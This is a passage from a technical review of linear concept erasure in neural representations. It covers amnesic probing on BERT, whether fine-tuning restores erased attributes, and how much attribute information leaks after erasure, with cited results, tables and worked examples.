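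The projected vectors may also be unlike anything the later layers received in training. Suppose natural representations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the attribute is whether the second coordinate is positive. Erasing the attribute moves (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0), inside the circle, where there are no natural representations. LEACE does the same as the orthogonal projection here, so even the smallest guarding edit leaves the region of natural data. A linear score changes predictably there, but training never constrained what a nonlinear layer computes for such a point.

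Later layers can enlarge the resulting error. If each of twelve layers increased the error by 20%, the final error would be about nine times the original. Layers can also shrink the error, so the net effect has to be measured.

### Erasing part of speech from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the most common experiment of this kind. They used INLP to erase six linguistic properties from BERT, a 12-layer model that represents each word by 768 numbers, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

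Any large edit can lower accuracy, so they compared each erasure with removing the same number of random directions. They first edited only the final representations, just before the word-prediction layer. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before the edit was about 94%.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
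|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear classifier could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing this information did not harm word prediction. A representation can therefore contain information that the word-prediction layer doesn't use.

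When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

### Is the random control fair?

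In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment on the final representations for three of the properties and compared INLP with two more precise erasers. Each cell gives the accuracy after erasure, then the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy without any edit was 94.1%.

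| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, whereas erasure always did more damage with mean projection and LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the newer methods can show whether the model depends on a property in cases where INLP cannot.

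A simple explanation for INLP's two failures, which the paper doesn't give, is that the random control was almost certain to do more damage than INLP, whether or not BERT used the property. In this replication, INLP used 779 directions for grammatical role and 765 for fine part of speech, but BERT's representations have only 768 dimensions. Removing 779 random directions removes everything, and removing 765 leaves three dimensions. INLP's own directions overlap, so they remove less. In a version of the experiment with hidden words, 738 INLP directions reduced the rank of the data (its number of independent dimensions) by only 425.

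Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because they remove at most 45 directions. However, the random control matches only the number of directions removed, not the size of the edit. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between original and edited representations of hidden words. For grammatical role, it was 0.97 after random removal, 0.89 after LEACE and 0.81 after mean projection. With an orthogonal projection, the squared cosine similarity is the share of a vector's squared length that remains. Mean projection therefore removed about a third of the squared length, and the random control about 6%. A stricter control would remove directions that are unrelated to grammar but whose removal changes the representations by the same amount.

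A second control in amnesic probing partly addresses this concern. Researchers attach the correct label of the erased property to each edited representation and retrain the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the erasure probably removed little else that the task needs. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiments, accuracy recovered to 96.6–96.8% with mean projection and LEACE, slightly above the original 94.1%. With INLP, it reached only 87.1% for grammatical role and 92.2% for fine part of speech.

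This control retrains the classifier, so it measures what information is left rather than how well the old weights can use it. Mean projection and LEACE have the same kernel, and after retraining their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, as expected from the equivalence theorem. With the old weights, they differed much more. Erasing grammatical role lowered accuracy by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE, although both remove the same linear information. So even with a precise eraser, the drop in accuracy isn't a direct measure of how much a model relies on a property.

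### Which layer matters?

To study the middle layers, Elazar and colleagues ran BERT up to one layer, applied a projection fitted to that layer's representations, and then ran the later layers unchanged. They also trained new linear classifiers on the later layers' representations to see whether the erased property could be predicted again.

When BERT could see the word, later layers often recovered coarse part of speech after it was erased from an earlier layer. If the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, new classifiers trained on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than without the edit. Erasure in the upper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. When the word was hidden, the pattern reversed. After erasure at layer 2, accuracy on the later layers stayed between 32.7% and 42.1%, close to the 31.8% achieved by always guessing the most common class.

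A small effect on word prediction is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may not need the property at that layer, or later layers may have rebuilt it.

The choice of eraser can also change which layer seems most important. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the middle-layer experiment with visible words and 18 part-of-speech classes. INLP removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. They concluded that the effect of part of speech on BERT's predictions is concentrated in layer 11.

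Elazar and colleagues had already found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words, even though they used INLP. Erasing coarse part of speech at that layer reduced accuracy by 41 points more than the random control did. The controls may explain why the two INLP experiments disagree. Elazar and colleagues removed as many random directions as INLP did and plotted the difference between the two. Belrose and colleagues' random control removed only 18 dimensions, which is a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP, which removed 360. INLP's peak at layer 6 may therefore reflect how much damage removing any 360 dimensions does at that layer.

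The result for layer 11 also depends on the input. When words were masked, Elazar and colleagues found that removing coarse part of speech had the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12.

### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing fits projections in sequence to erase a property at every layer, which prevents later layers from rebuilding it. INLP would be unsuitable because it removes so many dimensions that repeated use makes a model produce gibberish.

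Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models in two families, LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. They labelled the words with a tagging program, then used about four million tokens to fit the projections and another four million to test the models. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions at every layer.

The table gives the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The last column shows a baseline that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency.

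| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
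| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had almost no effect, while erasing part of speech made every model much worse. Belrose and colleagues consider this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They also note that an experiment with SAL alone would have exaggerated how much the models rely on it.

The same objection applies to LEACE. With SAL, all seven models did worse than the baseline that ignores context, and with LEACE three of the four Pythia models did. Lost information alone cannot explain this, because a retrained output layer could match the baseline by ignoring the scrubbed representations and predicting each token from its frequency. The unchanged layers must therefore have turned the edited vectors into misleading predictions.

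This gives a lower bound on the damage that isn't due to lost information. In Pythia 12B, LEACE raised the score by 2.58 bits per byte, from 0.62 to 3.20. The final score is 0.54 above the baseline, so at least that much of the increase comes from how the unchanged layers handled the edited vectors. The true amount is probably larger, because the scrubbed representations surely still contain context information that a retrained model could use. For SAL the lower bound is 2.03 bits per byte, although some of that may come from the constant missing in that version of SAL.

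LLaMA's scores after LEACE stay below the baseline, so the argument gives no lower bound for LLaMA. Part of the increase could still come from unfamiliar inputs to the later layers rather than from lost information. Retraining those layers on the scrubbed representations and measuring how much of the increase remains could separate the two causes. The random control cannot, because removing a few random directions barely changes the representations and so doesn't produce equally unfamiliar inputs.

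### Keeping edits close to natural data

If unfamiliar inputs cause much of the damage, an edit that keeps representations close to natural ones should do less damage. Avitan and colleagues designed MANCE on this principle. It restricts each step to directions in which nearby natural representations vary.

The tests of MANCE used representations from the middle layer of 13 language models and three attributes: gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response. After LEACE, a new nonlinear classifier was still, on average, 19.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting the attribute than always guessing the majority class. Applying MANCE after LEACE reduced this gap to 1.5 points. Both averages cover the 38 of 39 combinations of model and attribute in which accuracy on a second property, such as profession, fell by at most one point.

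Avitan and colleagues also compared their strongest version of MANCE with a variant whose steps could go in any direction. With the same one-point limit, MANCE left 1.6 points of leakage and met the limit in 33 of the 39 cases, while the unrestricted variant left 5.7 points and met it in 20. This supports the idea that edits do less damage when they stay near natural data. However, the variant also used one fixed step size instead of a separate limit for each representation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

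These results are only indirect evidence about an unchanged network, because they come from newly trained classifiers. Unlike the later layers of a fixed model, those classifiers can adapt to unfamiliar vectors. MANCE is also slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes in one test compared with 3.7 seconds, and harder to deploy because it has to look up the nearest natural representations for every new input.

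### Erasure as an explanation of a fixed model

Amnesic probing assumes that the change in a model's predictions after erasing a property shows how the model uses that property. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on data where the true effect of changing a property could be measured.

In one of their datasets, a model diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a post on a medical forum. A simulation first picks the disease and then the symptoms it causes, and GPT-4o writes the post. To find the effect of a symptom, the researchers change it in the simulation, update any symptoms that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the post again with the same narrator and outline. The difference between the model's predictions for the two posts is the true effect.

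For LEACE, they averaged the representations of all the words in a post, erased the symptom from the average and recorded how the prediction changed. They compared this with a matching method that edits nothing. It finds the three most similar posts in which the symptom has the new value and uses the model's predictions for those. It measures similarity with a separate network fine-tuned to diagnose the disease.

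In the table, a perfect explanation has an error of zero. The ordering score is the share of comparisons in which the explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model explained | Error, LEACE | Error, matching | Ordering, LEACE | Ordering, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
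| Qwen 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

LEACE ranked the effects on individual posts no better than chance. It ranked the overall importance of the symptoms somewhat better, with an average ordering score of 0.62, compared with 0.86 for matching on the same three models. For DeBERTa, two of LEACE's three highest-ranked symptoms were among the three with the largest true effects.

Part of the reason may be that erasure gives the model unfamiliar inputs, whereas matching gives it only ordinary posts. LEACE also removes the linear information about a symptom's value, whereas the true effect is that of changing the value, for example from mild to absent. In addition, all the symptoms in this dataset have a common cause, so a symptom's covariance with the representation includes signs of the disease and of other symptoms, and LEACE removes part of those signals too. Toker and colleagues did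 not test which of these explanations matters most.

They applied LEACE to only one of their three datasets. In the other two, properties such as gender or occupation always have some value, so the researchers considered erasing a property an ill-defined substitute for changing its value.

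## Does fine-tuning bring the attribute back, and must the projection be refitted?

A projection P prevents linear recovery of the attribute only if PΣxz = 0, where Σxz is the covariance between the representation and the attribute. Fine-tuning the network changes Σxz, and erasure at an earlier layer can change it too. PΣxz may then no longer be zero, in which case some of the attribute is linearly recoverable after the old projection.

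### How a projection goes out of date

Suppose fine-tuning changes the covariance from Σxz to Σxz + Δ. The old projection still removes Σxz, so the covariance that remains is

P(Σxz + Δ) = PΔ.

The original projection still removes all the covariance with the attribute if fine-tuning changes that covariance only along the removed direction, even if the attribute becomes much stronger, but a change in any other direction leaves some covariance behind.

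For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of men and women, with mean representations (0, 1) and (0, −1). The projection sets the second coordinate to zero, so both means become (0, 0). Fine-tuning moves the unprojected means to (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, −1). The direction between them has turned by only 17 degrees, but after the old projection the means are (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0).

How much this reveals depends on how much the first coordinate varies within each gender. If it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a linear classifier can predict gender with 62% accuracy, but if the standard deviation is 0.1, the accuracy is 99.9%. A small turn can therefore bring back nearly all of the attribute. Refitting the projection fixes this by removing the direction (0.3, 1) instead.

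The rest of the eraser goes out of date too. The constant in LEACE preserves an unchanged classifier's average score only if the mean representation is still μ. If the mean moves to μ′, the erasure shifts the average score by −w · (I − P)(μ′ − μ). LEACE also derives its projection's range from the old covariance matrix, so its edit may no longer be the smallest possible. SPLINCE preserves the representation's old covariance with the task label, which may differ from the new one.

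Checking a projection takes little work. One can apply it to new representations with known attribute labels and compare the group means.

### Fitting projections in sequence

Concept scrubbing, which erases an attribute at every layer, refits the projection each time the representations change. The algorithm in *LEACE* works as follows:

1. Compute the first layer's representations for all examples.
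2. Fit LEACE to them and apply it.
3. Pass the erased representations through the next layer of the network.
4. Fit a new LEACE projection to the result, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

Belrose and colleagues warn that the projections may fail if they are all fitted on the unedited model and then switched on together. This approach would be simpler, but each erasure changes the inputs to every later layer.

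In a constructed example, a layer has two coordinates, a and b, and the data contain equal numbers of men and women. Coordinate a is 0 for men, and is 1 or −1 equally often for women. Coordinate b is 1 for men and −1 for women. The next layer computes ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b).

| First layer | Men's average at second layer | Women's average at second layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
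| With b erased | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

A projection fitted to the unedited second layer removes the direction (1, −1). Once the first erasure is applied, the groups differ along (1, 1) instead. The two directions are at right angles, so an orthogonal second projection leaves the whole difference in place, even though each projection works when used alone. The sequential algorithm finds the new difference and removes it.

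Fitting the projections in sequence takes more storage or computation. Belrose and colleagues stored every example's representations between layers, which took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them avoids the storage, but computation then grows with the square of the number of layers. Anyone who later fine-tunes the network has to repeat the procedure from the first layer whose output changed.

### Fine-tuning first

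The easiest way to avoid an outdated projection is to fit it after fine-tuning. In their experiments on professors and toxic text, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned the network for the task, fitted a projection to its final representations, and then refitted a logistic regression. They repeated this for each random seed, so every fine-tuned network had its own projection.

Because the network does not change after the projection, the attribute stays linearly guarded on the data used for fitting. How much accuracy drops still depends on how closely the task and the attribute are linked. A fine-tuned network already has a linear classifier on top. One could keep it instead of refitting it, but these experiments don't test that.

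### Fine-tuning with a fixed projection

If a projection stays fixed while the layers before it train, the network can learn to carry the attribute in another direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a linear model.

One of the model's input features is the attribute. A matrix E maps the features to a representation, a fixed orthogonal projection P is applied to it, and a linear classifier with weights w computes the score from the result. Before erasure, the model is fully trained and the attribute has coefficient β in its score.

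Erasure sets this coefficient to zero. The model has lost a useful predictor, so its errors now covary with the attribute, and training tries to reduce them. Assume squared error and uncorrelated features with variance 1. One training step of size η then adds

ηβPᵀw

to the column of E that carries the attribute. Pᵀw is the classifier's effective weight vector, so the attribute reappears in exactly the direction that the classifier uses. Its coefficient in the score rises from 0 to ηβ‖Pᵀw‖² in the first step. The old trace of the attribute, along the removed direction, receives no gradient and stays as it was.

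Freezing the classifier doesn't prevent this, because the formula describes a change to E alone. An unchanged classifier can start relying on the attribute again if the network before it keeps training. The pressure is absent only if β is zero, meaning the attribute doesn't help predict the task in the fine-tuning data.

With enough training, the linear model returns to its original reliance on the attribute. Stopping early can help when other features largely predict the attribute, because the model first uses those features to remove part of the extra loss caused by erasure. Fel and colleagues considered a simplified version of the model in which the other features explain 90% of the attribute's variance. At the best stopping point, reliance on the attribute is back to 53% of its original level, and only 2% of the extra loss remains. If the other features were unrelated to the attribute,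 reducing the extra loss to 2% would bring reliance back to 86%.

Fel and colleagues saw a similar shift in DINOv2, an image network from Meta. They trained it on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in all 2,066 training images. Instead of using a projection, they penalised the classifier for responding to the background direction. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background information moved to a new direction. When they recomputed the direction every 50 training steps, the penalty followed this shift, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

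Fine-tuning does not always undo an edit. OSCaR reduced RoBERTa's stereotyped answers, and the reduction persisted through full fine-tuning, although Dev and colleagues didn't measure how much gender information the model's representations still contained.

### Alternating fine-tuning and refitting

Refitting the projection during training removes new linear traces of the attribute, but training can then favour nonlinear ones. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues suggested building concept scrubbing into training, but left open whether the optimiser would then encode the attribute "in completely nonlinear ways".

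Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network with one nonlinear block before the projection and one after it. Each block added its output to its input. The input had six task features and one attribute feature, and all seven helped predict a yes-or-no label. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the attribute and 65.2% without it. They trained the network, inserted a projection and continued training for 6,000 steps, refitting the projection at regular intervals.

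When the projection was refitted every 20 steps or less often, the attribute came back in linear form between refits. A linear regression on the projected representations could explain 90% to 93% of its variance. Each new erasure then reduced the network's accuracy to about 50%, below the 65.2% it could have reached without the attribute. The attribute had reappeared in directions that also carried task features, so erasing it removed those features too.

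With a fixed projection, the two kinds of feature slowly separated again over a long training run. A new projection at the end then removed mostly the attribute, and accuracy fell only slightly below the best possible without the attribute. Refitting occasionally during training can therefore reduce accuracy more than refitting once at the end.

When the projection was refitted at least every 10 steps, a linear regression could explain at most 1.4% of the attribute's variance. But accuracy after a new erasure was still 80%, a level that is impossible without the attribute. A nonlinear model recovered 99% of the attribute's variance from the same representations. These results come from a single training run.

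The network had encoded the attribute roughly as a product with a task feature. Suppose one coordinate equals z × t, where z is the attribute, coded as 1 or −1, and t is a task feature that averages zero in both groups. The product also averages zero in both groups, so a linear classifier learns nothing about z from it. A later layer that also receives t can multiply the coordinate by t to get z × t², which is positive for one group and negative for the other. ReLU layers can approximate such products.

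A linear classifier cannot use this code. Fel and colleagues removed the block after the projection, leaving only a linear classifier. The network's accuracy fell to 50%, although a nonlinear model could still recover 93% of the attribute's variance. Frequent refitting can therefore stop a final linear classifier from using the attribute, but it offers much less protection in the middle of a network, where later layers can learn to decode the product.

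DINOv2 gave similar results. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9 while training all of the network's weights. At that layer, a new linear classifier detected the background with an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear one exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear classifiers could detect the background again. When Fel and colleagues applied the erasers to the final representation instead, a new nonlinear classifier also failed to detect it.

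These results only partly answer Belrose and colleagues' question. In the small network, a nonlinear model could recover 98% of the attribute's variance after the first erasure, before any further training. Training then strengthened this existing nonlinear trace, and the later block learned to use it. The high AUROC at layer 9 of DINOv2 may also come partly from traces that were present from the start. The experiments also don't show what would happen in a large language model scrubbed at every layer during training.

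### Fine-tuning language models after debiasing

Most experiments on language models reduce bias by changing the training data, not by applying a projection, so they provide only indirect evidence about projections. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict professions from biographies, using either the original data or one of three altered versions. They then froze the network and trained a new classification layer on the original data.

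The table shows the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women. It also shows how easily a classifier can extract gender from the representations (higher values mean more easily).

| Fine-tuning data | Ease of extracting gender | Correlation before new classifier | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Women and men balanced by duplicating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
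| Women and men balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples seemed to work best, but most of the improvement disappeared with the new classifier. The representations contained almost as much gender information as those of the network trained on the original data, so the improvement had come mainly from the old classification layer. Orgad and colleagues conclude that how easily gender can be extracted predicts how much bias a new classifier will bring back. The last row is weaker support for this than it looks, because deleting words had lowered the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.70, so there was little improvement to lose.

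More of the improvement remained in a second task, matching pronouns to professions. The original model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 6.63 points higher on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on those that contradict them. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training examples reduced this difference to 2.30. Training a new classifier on the original data raised it to 3.67, compared with 6.07 for the network without debiasing.

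Bias can also return when the whole network is fine-tuned. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) examined two classification tasks, including predicting occupations from biographies. Reducing bias in the language model before fine-tuning had little effect on its behaviour afterwards, and bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation. This fits Fel and colleagues' linear model, where the attribute returns because it helps to predict the task label.

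*PEFTDebias* (2023) trains a small set of extra parameters to reduce bias, then freezes them while the rest of the model learns a new task. The frozen parameters are meant to stop the model from acquiring new bias. This may not work, because in the linear model the projection is also frozen, yet the attribute returns through the weights that are still training.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduces bias in a language model, replaces its classification layer, and fine-tunes the whole model on a new task without further debiasing. The same design could test projections directly, with a projection replacing the initial debiasing step. One could measure the TPR gap and the recoverable gender information after fine-tuning, and compare a fixed projection with one refitted at the end.

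Fine-tuning can bring back erased concepts in image generators. This is only an analogy, because the erasure methods there change the model's weights instead of projecting its representations. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion with several methods, then fine-tuned the models on four pictures of a dog. The success rate of attempts to generate a gun rose from 2% to 24% with the erasure method ESD, but only from 8% to 10% with UCE. Li and colleagues reduced the problem with an erasure method that doesn't change the parts of the network that fine-tuning tends to preserve. With their method, the rate rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 34% without this protection. They caution that no such method is guaranteed to withstand fine-tuning on the erased concept itself.

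## What can still be learned about the attribute after erasure?

Information about the attribute can leak from both the projected representations and the task classifier's outputs, such as predicted professions or their probabilities. Someone with access to either one can try to predict the attribute by training a new classifier on it. Refitting the task classifier can change how much its outputs leak, but not how much the representations leak, because they stay the same. The outputs cannot contain any information about the attribute beyond what is in the representations, but they can make that information easier to extract.

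### How outputs can reveal a guarded attribute

A multiclass logistic regression turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores. Under linear guardedness, men and women have the same average scores, but their average probabilities can differ because softmax is nonlinear.

Suppose again that a coordinate x is 0 for every man, and 1 or −1 equally often for women. A classifier gives three professions the scores 2x, −2x and 1.

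| Person | Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Man (x = 0) | 0, 0, 1 | 21%, 21%, 58% |
| Woman (x = 1) | 2, −2, 1 | 72%, 1%, 27% |
| Woman (x = −1) | −2, 2, 1 | 1%, 72%, 27% |

Each score has the same average for men and women, but the third profession's probability is 58% for every man and 27% for every woman. A second linear classifier that receives these probabilities can predict gender perfectly. *LEACE* also mentions this possibility. In this example, the predicted profession alone reveals gender, because the classifier predicts the third profession for every man and no woman.

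Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that predicted labels can reveal the attribute after erasure. If several linear boundaries divide the space into regions, and everyone in a region has the same attribute value, then some multiclass classifier's labels reveal the attribute almost completely. In their simplest case, the data form one cluster in each quadrant of a plane, and opposite quadrants share an attribute value. A classifier with four labels can assign a different label to each quadrant, so the label reveals the attribute.

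They tested this on the biographies after erasing gender from BERT's representations with RLACE. They trained a softmax classifier together with a second classifier that predicted gender from the first one's output. Four to eight labels were enough to recover gender perfectly. These labels did not stand for professions, because the softmax classifier was trained only to reveal gender. The result is therefore a worst case, and an ordinary profession classifier may leak much less. An unchanged classifier learned its weights before the erasure and for another purpose, so there is no particular reason to expect it to leak nearly as much as the worst case, though the theory doesn't rule out a partial leak.

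Ravfogel and colleagues proved that when the task has only two labels, a linear classifier's decisions can't reveal gender if no linear classifier can predict it. Each yes-or-no decision compares a linear score with a threshold, so guessing gender from the decision is itself linear classification. They also derived a bound for equally large groups. If no linear classifier predicts gender more than ε percentage points above chance, the shares of men and women who get a "yes" differ by at most 2ε points.

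LEACE doesn't guarantee the condition in this theorem, because it rules out improvement in convex losses and the error rate is not convex. Suppose every man scores 0, three quarters of women score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, but a threshold of 0.5 gives a "yes" to 75% of women and to no men. In practice the leak may be small. For 15 random pairs of professions, Ravfogel and colleagues found that ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less about gender than two-label classifiers trained to reveal it.

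Refitting can increase or decrease output leakage, since it may give more or less weight to whatever differs between the groups. In *LEACE*, for example, the TPR gap partly returned after refitting, which means decisions became more dependent on gender.

### Error on new data

Because LEACE estimates the direction it removes, a small difference between the group means remains on new data. He and colleagues estimate its size after rescaling the data so that every direction has variance 1 within each group. Let d be the number of dimensions, n the number of fitting examples and p the share of examples with the attribute. Each coordinate of the estimated mean difference then has an error variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser removes one direction, and the errors in the other d − 1 directions leave a mean difference with a squared length of about

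(d − 1)/(np(1 − p)).

The squared difference therefore grows as d/n. It does not depend on how strongly the representation originally encoded the attribute, as long as that signal was much larger than the estimation error.

On normally distributed data, a linear score aligned with the remaining difference would reach an AUROC of Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p)))), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With d = 768 dimensions and equally large groups (p = 0.5), this gives 0.89 for n = 1,000 fitting examples, 0.65 for 10,000 and 0.55 for 100,000. A real attacker would do worse, because they would also have to estimate the direction of the difference.

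He and colleagues fitted each eraser on about 93,000 CelebA images. On those images, a linear classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new images, linear classifiers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the network that produced the representations. This is about what one would expect from the formula for a fitting set of that size.

### Nonlinear classifiers

Fitting the erasure on more data doesn't help against nonlinear classifiers, because groups with identical means can still differ in spread or shape. On the same CelebA representations, a small neural network predicted the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903.

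In Avitan and colleagues' language-model tests, nonlinear classifiers beat the majority guess by 19 points after LEACE, but by only about 9 points once the researchers also removed the two directions in which the groups' covariance matrices differed most. Roughly half of this leakage seems to come from a difference in spread that a linear projection can also reduce. Applying MANCE after both steps reduced the average advantage to about 0.1 points in the 37 of 39 cases where accuracy on a second property fell by at most 3 points. The classifiers were all one type of small network, so a stronger one might recover more.

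On CelebA, Avitan and colleagues found that linear erasers left only 4 to 7 points of leakage. This is compatible with the AUROC of almost 0.9 because many facial attributes are rare or very common, so always guessing the majority class is already accurate and leaves little room for improvement. Avitan and colleagues also used 1,200 training images for each attribute, while He and colleagues' attackers had about 23,000.

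A nonlinear eraser can remove more information about the attribute, with some loss of task accuracy. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to turn each representation into a code that is statistically independent of the attribute. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from the code and the attribute label, so the code has to keep everything else. On BERT's representations of the biographies, new classifiers predicted gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, and profession with about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear eraser, gave 56% accuracy on professions, or 61% when it used profession labels. On LLaMA's representations, the new method gave about 63% accuracy on gender and 81% on professions.

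An unchanged classifier can't use these codes directly because it learned its weights in a different space. Decoding everyone's code with the same gender label would return vectors in the original space. These vectors would depend only on the code, so they would contain no more information about gender than the code does. Simai and colleagues use the decoder similarly to change an attribute, but their profession accuracies come from classifiers trained on the codes.

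*LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute, without destroying useful information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data are generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

### Knowing the task label

As the example of nurses and surgeons showed, overall guardedness can leave differences between men and women within a profession. To analyse them, He and colleagues distinguish two ways of inferring an attribute:

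- Imputation uses the task label alone. If most professors are men, knowing that someone is a professor already suggests a gender.
- Conditional leakage is whatever the representation adds once the task label is known.

Let the task label y and the attribute z both be 0 or 1, and measure their association by

β = P(y = 1 | z = 1) − P(y = 1 | z = 0).

Someone who knows only the task label y can predict the attribute z with an AUROC of up to ½ + |β|/2, which He et al. call the imputation ceiling. If an attacker who sees only the representations exceeds this ceiling, there must be conditional leakage. A result below the ceiling doesn't show that the representations are safe, because the attacker may be bad at inferring the task label.

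The covariance that an eraser removes mixes the two sources. Let q be the share of examples with y = 1. For each task label, let C₀ and C₁ be the covariance between representation and attribute among examples with that label, ν₀ and ν₁ the mean representations, and h₀ and h₁ the shares with z = 1. Then

Σxz = (1 − q)C₀ + qC₁ + q(1 − q)(h₁ − h₀)(ν₁ − ν₀).

The first two terms are the within-task part. The last term is the task-mediated part, which arises because the attribute is more common under one task label and the two labels have different mean representations.

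In the four-group example, x₁ is the profession label plus noise and x₂ is gender. With gender coded as 0 or 1, the within-task part is (0, 0.18) and the task-mediated part is (0.40, 0.32). LEACE removes the direction of their sum, (0.40, 0.50), which contains a lot of task signal. It also leaves conditional leakage, since the remaining coordinate averages 0.2 for male professors and 1.8 for female professors and distinguishes them with an AUROC of 0.87.

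### Why both kinds of guardedness cannot hold

When β is not zero, no eraser can guard the attribute both overall and within each task label unless it also removes the linear task signal. He and colleagues' proof is short. Suppose that a linear score is guarded within each task label, so its average is g₁ for everyone with y = 1 and g₀ for everyone with y = 0, whatever their attribute. In a group where a share π has y = 1, the average score is g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀). The averages of the two attribute groups therefore differ by

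β(g₁ − g₀).

Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score no longer separates the task labels on average.

SPLINCE must also leave some covariance between the representations and the attribute among the examples of at least one task label, because it preserves the representations' covariance with the task label.

Nonlinear erasure doesn't avoid the problem either. The same argument works for the average of any function of the score, so a representation that is fully independent of an associated attribute but still useful for the task must have conditional leakage. Such leakage is possible even when β is zero. Suppose y and z are independent coin flips and the erased representation records only whether they match. The representation alone gives no information about z, but anyone who also knows y can work out z.

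### The predicted cost to the task

The same reasoning predicts how far overall guardedness shifts one group's scores relative to the other's. Suppose that, in both attribute groups, people with y = 1 score D points higher on average than people with y = 0. The group with more positives would then average βD points higher, so the eraser has to lower that whole group by βD relative to the other to make the averages equal. In the four-group example, β is 0.8 and D is 4, so the term −1.6z lowers men by 3.2 points relative to women.

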